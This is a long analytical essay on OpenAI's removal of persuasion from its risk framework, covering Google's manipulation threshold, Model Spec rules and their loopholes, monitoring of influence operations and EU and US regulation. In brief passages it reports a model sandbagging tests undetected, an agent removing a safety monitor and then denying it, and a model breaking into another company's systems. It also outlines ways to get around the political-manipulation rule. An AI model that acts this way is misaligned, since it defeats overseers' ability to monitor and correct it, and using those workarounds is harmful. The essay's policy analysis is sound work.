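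Google also refers to "expected" harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count. Google therefore only has to show that a persuasive model makes deaths likely enough, not certain. OpenAI's criteria could allow the same reasoning, but OpenAI never publicly applied it to persuasion.

The announcement has no figures for "substantially" or "severe", and no test score at which a model reaches the threshold. Google has therefore adopted a threshold without solving the problem of where to put it. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company would continue to invest in understanding and measuring the risk. If a model reaches the threshold, Google reviews a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk before releasing the model.

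In April 2026, Google added a lower tier called Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. By contrast, OpenAI had abolished its Low and Medium levels a year earlier.

The threshold builds on Google DeepMind's earlier research into how AI manipulates people, which probably includes the mechanism-based approach of El-Sayed and colleagues. If manipulation counts as a harm even when it fails, as it does for Akbulut and colleagues, testers can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics as well as how often they work. This makes testing easier in one way, because testers can look for the tactics in transcripts without needing anyone to change their mind, although people will disagree about where an emotional appeal becomes manipulation.

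### Will the model try?

A model can also be dangerous because it complies too readily with requests to persuade people of harmful things. Kowal and colleagues test this by directly instructing a model to do this to a user, without trying to trick it into breaking its rules, and checking whether it makes the attempt.

On topics that nearly everyone would agree are harmful, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried, up from 35% of cases for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the twelve models that Kowal and colleagues had tested in 2025, only two, both old and small, were more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro.

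These results came out in February 2026, almost five months after Google adopted its manipulation threshold. Google wasn't breaking its own rules, because the threshold concerns how much harm a model's manipulation could do, and a willing model may be bad at manipulation. But the results show that a company can have a better policy than a competitor and still have a model that is more willing to manipulate people. OpenAI looks good by this measure, partly because of how it trained its models.

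Refusal tests require few resources, and a company can rerun them for each release. However, they are a poor substitute for measuring persuasive power, because someone may still get past the refusals. The damage would then depend on how persuasive the model is, which refusal tests don't measure.

### Harder, or hard in a different way?

OpenAI's tests for persuasion were flawed, as were its tests for the risks it continued to track. The deep research system card describes these flaws unusually openly.

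In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI tested deep research on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI pointed out that these puzzles are not much like real attacks. Each gives the model a single clear task, a hint and a program that is certain to contain a flaw, while a real attacker has to search through a lot of noise, avoid being noticed and combine several weaknesses. The model could also look up answers online. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions, the success rate on university-level puzzles fell from 56.8% to 39%.

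OpenAI responded by planning better tests, and it had one within two months. For the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI built two simulated networks, one resembling a small online shop, and had the models try to attack them. The test was still artificial, but it was much closer to a real attack. Neither model could complete either attack unless OpenAI gave it code for part of the solution.

In the same February card, OpenAI admitted that its persuasion tests missed what mattered in the real world and promised to reconsider its approach. Seven weeks later, it removed persuasion from its tracked categories. OpenAI treated the weakness of its hacking tests as a reason to build better ones, but did not do the same for persuasion.

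Companies can't test the final step of making a biological weapon, because that would mean asking volunteers to make a pathogen. OpenAI relied mostly on written questions about laboratory work, along with the opinions of experts who had tried the model. For AI self-improvement, its tests included questions from its own job interviews, which it noted cover about an hour of work, while real research projects take months or years.

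Researchers can observe persuasion directly, which makes it easier to measure in that respect than anything OpenAI still tracks. They can have a model argue with a volunteer about tax policy, see whether the volunteer changes their mind, and explain the study afterwards.

They can also do it at scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took part in the *Science* experiments on what makes AI persuasive. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, these involved more than 76,000 participants and 19 models, an average of about 4,000 people per model. If OpenAI recruited 4,000 people for its next release, half could talk to the new model and half to the old one. If their answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a gap the size of AI's 4.1-point lead over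 the coached debaters. At $5 per participant, the test would cost $20,000.

Recruiting expert humans for comparison and checking a month later whether the effect had lasted would add to the cost, but the whole study would still be inexpensive for OpenAI. The delay would be a bigger inconvenience, though the company could release a model based on the first results and publish the follow-up later. It wouldn't need to repeat the study for every small update.

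The difficulty is interpreting the result after the test. If a test shows that a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, the remaining steps to mass death are few and fairly clear. But a 13-point shift in opinion could mean a few thousand votes or several hundred thousand, and a model that persuades people to get vaccinated could get the same score.

OpenAI's criterion requires test results to reflect the potential for severe harm. Persuasion scores do this badly, so persuasion fails on a strict reading. But a strict reading would also have been hard to meet for the puzzles OpenAI was using to test for hacking in February 2025, which by OpenAI's own account did not represent how real attacks work. OpenAI tracked hacking anyway and improved the tests over time.

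Even if the link between persuasive ability and harm is uncertain, a company can set a threshold for the ability itself. For example, it could require a review of any model that persuades people significantly better than the best human experts do, or whose effect is still large after a month. Such a threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but so were the ones OpenAI set in 2023, which it called speculative and was still able to test against.

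More recently, OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly in a test without its monitors noticing. A model that did this without being told to could hide its skill in any other category, such as hacking or biology, as easily as its skill at persuasion.

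## Do the replacement rules and monitoring do the same job?

All three replacements that OpenAI named for the persuasion category existed before it dropped the category. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had already listed the rule on political manipulation among those in the February 2025 Model Spec. OpenAI's usage policies already banned political campaigning and lobbying, and the company had been reporting on influence operations since at least May 2024. OpenAI therefore removed one protection without adding another, which was harmless only if the existing ones already did what the persuasion tests did. They do useful things that the tests never did, but they don't replace most of what the tests did.

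### The rule on political manipulation

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a long list of instructions with worked examples. The version dated 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, has one rule specifically about political persuasion (OpenAI, 2025). The model must not give advice or write content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. It may write political persuasion for a general audience, even in support of a named candidate. Users and developers can't switch the rule off.

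| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Write it |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse |
| Social media posts that use money worries to stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain | Refuse |
| A campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears of the Chinese Communist Party | Refuse |
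| Advice on turning Indian voters against their government | Refuse |
| A 41-year-old father leaning towards Candidate X asks the model to change his view | Give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him |

OpenAI forbids the model from tailoring an argument to the father, even though doing so seems harmless when he wants to be persuaded. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI also counts a flat refusal as a mistake. The approved answer still mentions points that might interest a parent of young daughters, so the difference between relevant information and tailored persuasion is small.

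The example about India is harder to reconcile with the rest. Indian voters are a group of nearly a billion people, and a speech for Candidate X is also meant to sway an electorate. Perhaps OpenAI objects to the request for a strategy or to the naming of a country, but it doesn't explain.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI described this rule as a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The actual rule is narrower and covers only the manipulation of specific people or groups. The model will write the speech for Candidate X, which might surprise someone who had read only the framework.

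The rule also covers only politics. A letter that plays on the neighbour's insecurities to sell him a worthless investment falls outside it. A separate rule in the Model Spec forbids helping with illegal activity, but it works only if the request reveals the crime. OpenAI concedes in a comment that the Model Spec doesn't specifically address some abuses its usage policies ban, such as spamming and scamming. These abuses are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what someone does with the text afterwards. So for fraud, OpenAI relies mainly on its other safeguards.

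The rules are stricter about violent extremism. The model should refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS, even with a disclaimer, and should try to dissuade a user who is thinking of joining.

### Ways around the rule

OpenAI places its rule on political manipulation under "restricted content", a category with an exception for text that users supply. The model may translate, paraphrase or correct such text as long as it adds nothing harmful. On a plain reading, a propagandist who has written a message aimed at young Britons could use the model to improve the English.

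OpenAI's reason for the exception is that a person who already has the content gains little from having it reworked. That makes sense for a bomb recipe, where the danger lies in the information, but less sense for propaganda, because a foreign operator may know what to say and lack only the fluent English to say it.

A campaign can also do the targeting itself, by asking for ten general speeches on different issues and paying to show each one to the people most likely to care about it. None of the ten requests would break the rule. OpenAI also tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

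These gaps arise because, when a developer builds a product on OpenAI's models, the model can't detect whether anyone else is using the product or what that person is shown. The same paragraph could be used in a student's essay or sent to a million phones.

### Later versions

The rule is slightly stronger in the Model Spec dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025). In the April version, the rule had the same authority as system messages, the background instructions that OpenAI sends its models. The October version puts the rule at a "root" level that no message can override, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI can still rewrite the Model Spec, but it can't use a system message to suspend the rule for one product while claiming to follow the document.

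The exception for general persuasion now covers content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the politician or topic. The model also gives more helpful refusals. It still won't write the letter about the neighbour's insecurities, but it now offers to draft a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

The most important addition since April is a set of "red-line principles". In one of them, OpenAI promises not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation with its models, or uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The word "scaled" goes beyond the older rule, which depends on a message's intended audience, not the number of copies sent. But scale can't be detected from a single request, so OpenAI has to keep this promise mostly by monitoring its customers.

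OpenAI also promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. It says it won't tune answers for revenue, or for time spent in the app that doesn't benefit the user. These promises address the danger that a company might use its popular chatbot to sway the people who talk to it every day, which the old persuasion tests could only measure. However, the promises are hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI only encourages developers who build on its models to follow the principles it adopted for its consumer products.

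Two more versions followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes of 18 August, such as new guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The notes don't mention political content. The version of 29 October was a much larger rewrite, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

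This rewrite probably left the political rule largely intact. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the two 2026 versions in detail and reports no change to the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red-line principles unchanged and considered the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

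Some of the new material bears on persuasion indirectly. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The new material also includes guidance on using memories of past chats, which matters because a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more information about its user than a canvasser does.

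In one of OpenAI's examples, reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, rather than order at once or refuse. It may use what it knows about people to help them think, but it shouldn't decide for them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example seems to fit that complaint, since few people would mind being asked. A user who has told the model about a fear of crime and then asks how to vote would be a much harder case.

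OpenAI has also found that the public doesn't fully agree with it about the limits on speech. In a 2025 exercise, it asked people to rank answers to prompts and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This suggests that any rule on political persuasion will be contentious, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's limits are wrong.

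### Does a ban on targeting cover what works?

The rule restricts one of the weakest techniques researchers have tested. In the *Science* experiments, personal information helped models much less than an instruction to argue with facts. The rule still allows a model to make a general, fact-filled case for a candidate, and the father in OpenAI's example would get something close to that. The models that beat the elite debaters could have made most of their arguments without knowing anything about the other person.

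The distinction is also hard to draw in a live conversation, because a good debater responds to whatever the other person has just said. This is a form of tailoring even if nobody supplied a profile beforehand. Unless the rule exempts it, the model could hardly discuss politics, but exempting it permits the method that has worked best in experiments.

There are still good reasons for the rule. The experiments mostly gave models ordinary facts about volunteers, such as their age and politics. They didn't test what happens when someone uses a neighbour's private insecurities against him. If manipulation is a harm in itself, that would be wrong even if it didn't work. The rule makes sense as a ban on treating people unfairly, but it does little to limit how much a model can shift opinion.

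### How closely the models follow it

OpenAI has stated in every version of the Model Spec since at least April 2025 that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document. It explains that it writes the document up to about three months ahead of what its models do, that training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and that no training process can cover every situation. It adds that a model may behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations.

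In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap for OpenAI by giving each model 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
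| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The trend is encouraging, though the newest model in the table did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from testing older models against rules OpenAI wrote after training those models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because those numbers don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

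The test provides very little evidence about political manipulation. With fewer than three conversations for each point on average, it can't give a reliable score for a single rule, and Guo and Wolfe don't report one. They also used simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. A propagandist whose request fails will reword it and try again. If a model broke a rule 13% of the time, and each new wording had the same independent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about half the time. The real rate for political manipulation could be much higher or lower than 13%. To measure it, OpenAI would need a larger test that includes attempts to trick the model.

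### The ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI's usage policies ban much of the political messaging that the Model Spec permits. The April and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec both include a note that the policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including "the generation of political messaging at scale". The ban applies whether or not a message targets anyone. A campaign manager who uses ChatGPT to write the speech for Candidate X is therefore breaking OpenAI's rules, even though the Model Spec permits the model to write it.

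It is sensible in principle for the model to assess the text and for OpenAI to assess the customer. If someone misuses help that looked harmless, OpenAI considers this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the person's account.

OpenAI can enforce a written ban only against campaigns it recognises. A high volume of similar messages would be a clue, as would a chatbot that keeps raising the same ballot measure with different people. But a small team that needs one excellent speech looks like any other customer, and so does a volunteer using a personal account. OpenAI also can't enforce the ban against somebody who runs a downloaded open model, because there is no account to close.

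### What investigators can find

Investigators can uncover operations that a test can't, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation. The operation's website carried academic work that the operators had copied and misattributed, along with an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The operators had also tried to hide where they came from.

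No persuasion test would have caught this, because the deception was mainly about who was behind the institute, and a mediocre model could have written the posts. The Model Spec might not have stopped it either, since a post praising a think tank to the general public needn't target anyone in particular. The media-labelling standards that OpenAI promoted in 2025 wouldn't have helped much, because labelling pictures as AI-made doesn't expose an article stolen from a human academic. Investigators, however, could connect the accounts, the website and the hidden operators, and defenders of monitoring say it is useful for making such connections.

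OpenAI judged that the campaign had probably reached relatively small audiences. This is mildly reassuring, but it has at least three possible explanations. The operators may have been bad at finding readers, OpenAI may have stopped them early, or OpenAI may mostly catch clumsy campaigns and miss skilful ones. A report on one campaign that OpenAI caught can't show which explanation is right, and even many such reports would leave out the campaigns that nobody noticed.

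Reach is also different from persuasion, since a few thousand long conversations might change more minds than a post that a million people scroll past. OpenAI can count the accounts it bans and estimate how many people saw their posts, but it would have to survey the audience to learn what effect the posts had. Private conversations don't even have a public view count.

The investigators' task is narrower than the old persuasion category in another way. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. If a party, company or government used a highly persuasive chatbot under its own name, that wouldn't meet the definition. The ban on campaigning might still apply, but the 2023 category would have covered the model's ability to persuade whether or not its user was hiding anything.

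### Flattery and emotional reliance

People worry about some kinds of influence that involve no propagandist. A chatbot may agree with its users too much, or become so important to them that they stop listening to anyone else. OpenAI's rules now address both dangers. Under the October 2026 version, the model should not tell people what they want to hear, Constantin reports. It should also encourage users' contact with the people around them and not become a substitute for those relationships, according to 日本時事新聞.

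The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the limits of relying on such standards. OpenAI released it in the same month that it dropped the persuasion category. The update made the model too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it only after people had been using it. Training seems to have produced behavior the developers didn't want, which OpenAI says it treats as a serious bug.

OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because flattery is easy to notice and the company controlled the product. A model that was unusually good at changing people's minds would be harder to spot, because people who have changed their minds for bad reasons generally think the reasons were good and see nothing to complain about.

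The latest Model Spec also has a new root-level rule on how a model should treat its overseers. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop it, and it must not hide or misrepresent relevant information. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. The model may therefore persuade its supervisors with honest arguments but not manipulate them. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to addressing the danger of a model talking its way past human control, but models may not obey it. Constantin reports that a week before OpenAI published the rule, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

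### What a test would add

OpenAI doesn't present the Model Spec as a substitute for capability testing. In March 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework covers the risks of advanced capabilities and the safeguards they require, while the Model Spec answers a "different but complementary question" about how models should behave. Guo and Wolfe also describe their compliance scores as a complement to the safety and capability tests that inform release decisions, but OpenAI no longer publishes a capability test for persuasion.

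Testing how persuasive models are before release would make the other safeguards easier to set. OpenAI justified its restriction on targeted political content by noting that its models were becoming more persuasive, and said it was looking for ways to allow more political content. Both positions are reasonable, but each depends on how persuasive the models are. Unless OpenAI measures this for each new model, it has little basis for deciding when to loosen or tighten the rule.

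The same is true of investigations. Suppose a covert campaign plans to hold 1.15 million conversations with voters, spread evenly over ten weeks, and would persuade 57,000 people, as in the earlier estimate. If OpenAI closes its accounts after three weeks, the campaign will have persuaded about 17,000. If the model were twice as persuasive and the investigation took just as long, that number would be about 34,000. To keep it at 17,000, investigators would have to close the accounts within ten or eleven days, and they could learn that before the campaign began only by measuring the new model's persuasiveness.

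## What regulation has required of OpenAI on manipulation

In May 2026, thirteen months after it stopped tracking persuasion, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four major risks in its new Frontier Governance Framework. The document explains how OpenAI meets Californian and EU rules for advanced AI. California's rules barely cover manipulation, so OpenAI returned to the subject because of the EU's rules.

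### How manipulation got onto the EU's list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". By default, these duties cover any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act only outlines the duties, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a Code of Practice, which describes one way of meeting them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

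OpenAI dropped persuasion while the EU was still settling its own list of risks. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had come out in March and opened the last round of drafting. In the debate over how much the Code should cover, some warned that lax rules would expose Europeans to cyberattacks, new weapons and easily spread disinformation. Others warned that a broad definition of systemic risk would burden developers so heavily that even low-risk models might not reach the market.

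The final text is a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and many other subjects are only examples for a company to consider when it looks for further risks.

OpenAI signed the Code that summer. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the Code's drafting name OpenAI's o3, which has no persuasion rating, as an example of a model with these duties.

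### A wider idea of harm

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual. The drafters singled out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The experiments give more support to their concern about conversations than to their concern about tailored messages.

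This definition covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a campaign that corrupted an election could count even if nobody died or lost money.

Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, the company tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. The Code treats these as "contributing characteristics", which make a risk more likely to be systemic but aren't necessary. Because the Code lists manipulation as a specified risk, companies can't choose whether to include it.

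A separate article of the AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, but that its conditions are hard to meet and partly subjective. The ban concerns what someone does with an AI system, whereas the Code is closer to OpenAI's old category because it concerns what a model could do before anyone has misused it.

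### What signatories have to do

For each specified risk, a company that follows the Code has to take these steps before it puts a new model on the EU market:

1. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen, and model the path from the AI to the harm.
2. Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
4. Compare the model with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance.
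5. Decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and go through the steps again before proceeding.

It then has to keep monitoring the model after release, in addition to the earlier tests.

The estimate in step 3 can be rough. Samwald and colleagues accept a single word such as "moderate", or a likelihood paired with an impact, such as unlikely but high-impact. A company with poor data on manipulation could therefore still give an estimate and explain its reasons.

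The tiers are harder to define, because a company has to base them on what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For manipulation, one tier could be the ability to outperform expert human persuaders. The Code requires tiers for the four specified risks, but a company may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

The Code's testing rules are much stricter than those OpenAI followed when it rated persuasion. Testers must try as hard as a realistic wrongdoer would to bring out the model's full ability, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. By contrast, OpenAI ran most of the persuasion tests for its deep research agent only on the released version. The Code also calls for independent outside testers, unless the company has searched for qualified ones and found none.

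The Code requires testing even in nascent fields, but it relaxes the qualifications for testers. A tester normally needs a doctorate, a published test method or three years' work in the field. For a nascent field, the Code accepts equivalent experience from a related one.

A company can skip some of the work if its new model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already assessed. To use this exemption for manipulation, it must show that the new model scores no higher than the older one on tests of both general ability and manipulation. A company that doesn't measure manipulation can't use the exemption, and a new flagship model would usually score too high on general ability to qualify anyway.

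### What OpenAI wrote about manipulation

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. None of those parts covered manipulation, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risk categories a year earlier.

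This probably explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains so little on manipulation. OpenAI gives three risk tiers each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with descriptions and examples. The upper tiers for the first two closely resemble the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI gives one short paragraph and no tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and adds that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although the document has no tier for manipulation.

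OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. It gives the example of influence operations, which its investigators already look for and report on.

The document's definition of manipulation suits that conclusion. OpenAI copied the Code's definitions of the cyber and CBRN risks almost word for word but rewrote the one for manipulation. Its version covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It leaves out the Code's references to high-stakes decision-makers, long conversations and influence that people can't detect. The examples aren't meant to be exhaustive, but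 all of them are campaigns, which investigators are best at finding. A model that talked one minister into a disastrous decision would fit the Code's definition much more easily than OpenAI's.

The table compares the Code's requirements for manipulation with what OpenAI has published.

| Step | What the Code requires | What OpenAI has published | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Always include it | Includes it, with a narrower definition | Mostly |
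| Scenarios and modelling | Both, for this risk | A general description of its process, with no scenario for manipulation | Unclear |
| Tests before release | State-of-the-art tests, normally with outside testers too | A preference for monitoring after release | Apparently not |
| Probability and severity | An estimate, which can be in words | Estimates for the other three risks only | No |
| Risk tiers | At least one measurable tier that the model hasn't reached | None | No |
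| Decision on release | Only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | A promise to review the tiers for each risk | Unclear, since manipulation has no tier |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Automated detection, human review and investigations | Largely |

### How OpenAI could defend the gaps

One possible defence is that the public document is only a summary, and OpenAI's full framework may contain tiers for manipulation that outsiders can't see. The Code lets a company remove sensitive material from the version it publishes, while the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, gets the full text within five business days of its approval.

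Secrecy is an unlikely reason for leaving them out, though, because OpenAI published its tiers for biological weapons and hacking, where a careless detail could do more damage than one about persuasion. The confidential version is also unlikely to have contained a finished method in May, when OpenAI was publicly describing its method as at an early stage.

Another defence is that manipulation is harder to divide into tiers, but OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them with the same word, "exploratory". "Nascency" is also an odd description of a risk that OpenAI was already testing for in 2024. OpenAI can fairly say that nobody has found a good way to estimate harm from a persuasion score. But where poor data prevents a complete assessment, the Code calls for particular care under the precautionary principle.

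OpenAI's strongest argument is that the Code encourages new methods. Samwald and colleagues write that if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, regulators should give it credit. Monitoring might qualify, since investigators can find a covert network that no test of a model would reveal. But OpenAI would have to demonstrate that safety, and it hasn't published evidence that its monitoring catches most manipulation or catches it early. It would also need to explain why tests add too little to be worth running when Google DeepMind (2026) runs them on its own models.

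These arguments help OpenAI more on testing than on estimates and tiers. The Code gives companies considerable choice over which tests are appropriate, but it requires an estimate for every identified risk and expressly rules out the alternative to tiers for the four specified risks, including manipulation. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but the Code contains no such qualification for manipulation.

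That doesn't prove OpenAI has broken the law, because neither following the Code nor departing from it is conclusive evidence of whether a company complies with the AI Act. OpenAI could try to satisfy the Act on manipulation in some other way, but it would then find it harder to rely on the Code for that part of its duties.

The Frontier Governance Framework also weakens OpenAI's 2025 reason for dropping persuasion, that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In the new document, severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework. Swindlers who took $10,000 from each victim would need 100,000 victims to reach the new threshold, rather than 20 million, though it is debatable whether a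 long-running fraud is a single incident. OpenAI says the two documents may use different definitions because they have different purposes. That is reasonable, but it means a harm too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework may count under the new one.

### Enforcement so far

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

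Two days before the powers took effect, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include assessing and reducing those risks. The article doesn't name the recipients. OpenAI was very probably one of them, and a question about Article 55 could easily bring up the missing estimate for manipulation.

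Neither the AI Office nor any independent reviewer appears to have commented publicly on OpenAI's treatment of manipulation. The AI Office may have raised it privately with OpenAI, since such exchanges are usually confidential. It may also have more urgent concerns. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases, but he was answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's runaway agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

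The EU also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's lead drafters had wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, and warned that hiring them would require higher pay and faster recruitment. A small team that has to choose among four risks will probably not start with manipulation, whose tests are the most disputed.

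The AI Office has opened a complaints tool to the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so people outside the office can push it to give manipulation a higher priority. Any researcher who thinks OpenAI should have a tier for manipulation can now complain to a regulator with the power to demand one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework for this. The law doesn't list manipulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

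- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A propaganda campaign doesn't meet this definition, even if it decides an election, because it involves none of the listed acts and a human normally directs it.

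Some kinds of manipulation could still meet the law's definition. Theft under the law includes theft by false pretences, or swindling, so an AI agent that ran scams on its own and took more than $1 billion could qualify if a court treated the whole scheme as one incident. Scams by a person who used the same model to write messages would not qualify, because a human would be in charge. A model that persuaded its supervisors to give it more freedom might also be evading their control, but the law would cover this only if it could result in mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

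New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered cases where at least 100 people are killed or seriously injured, or there is at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused by a weapon of mass destruction, or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Neither version names manipulation as a separate risk.

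Both states therefore treat manipulation as a way of causing some other harm, much as OpenAI does in the 2025 framework when it mentions social engineering as part of a cyberattack. American law alone would not require OpenAI to keep the paragraph on harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. On 18 August 2026, after one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to better reflect what future models can do. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

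OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that version by early December. When it announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework for its new practices, which may or may not be the same document. The 2025 framework, which doesn't include persuasion as a tracked category, remains in force until OpenAI replaces it.

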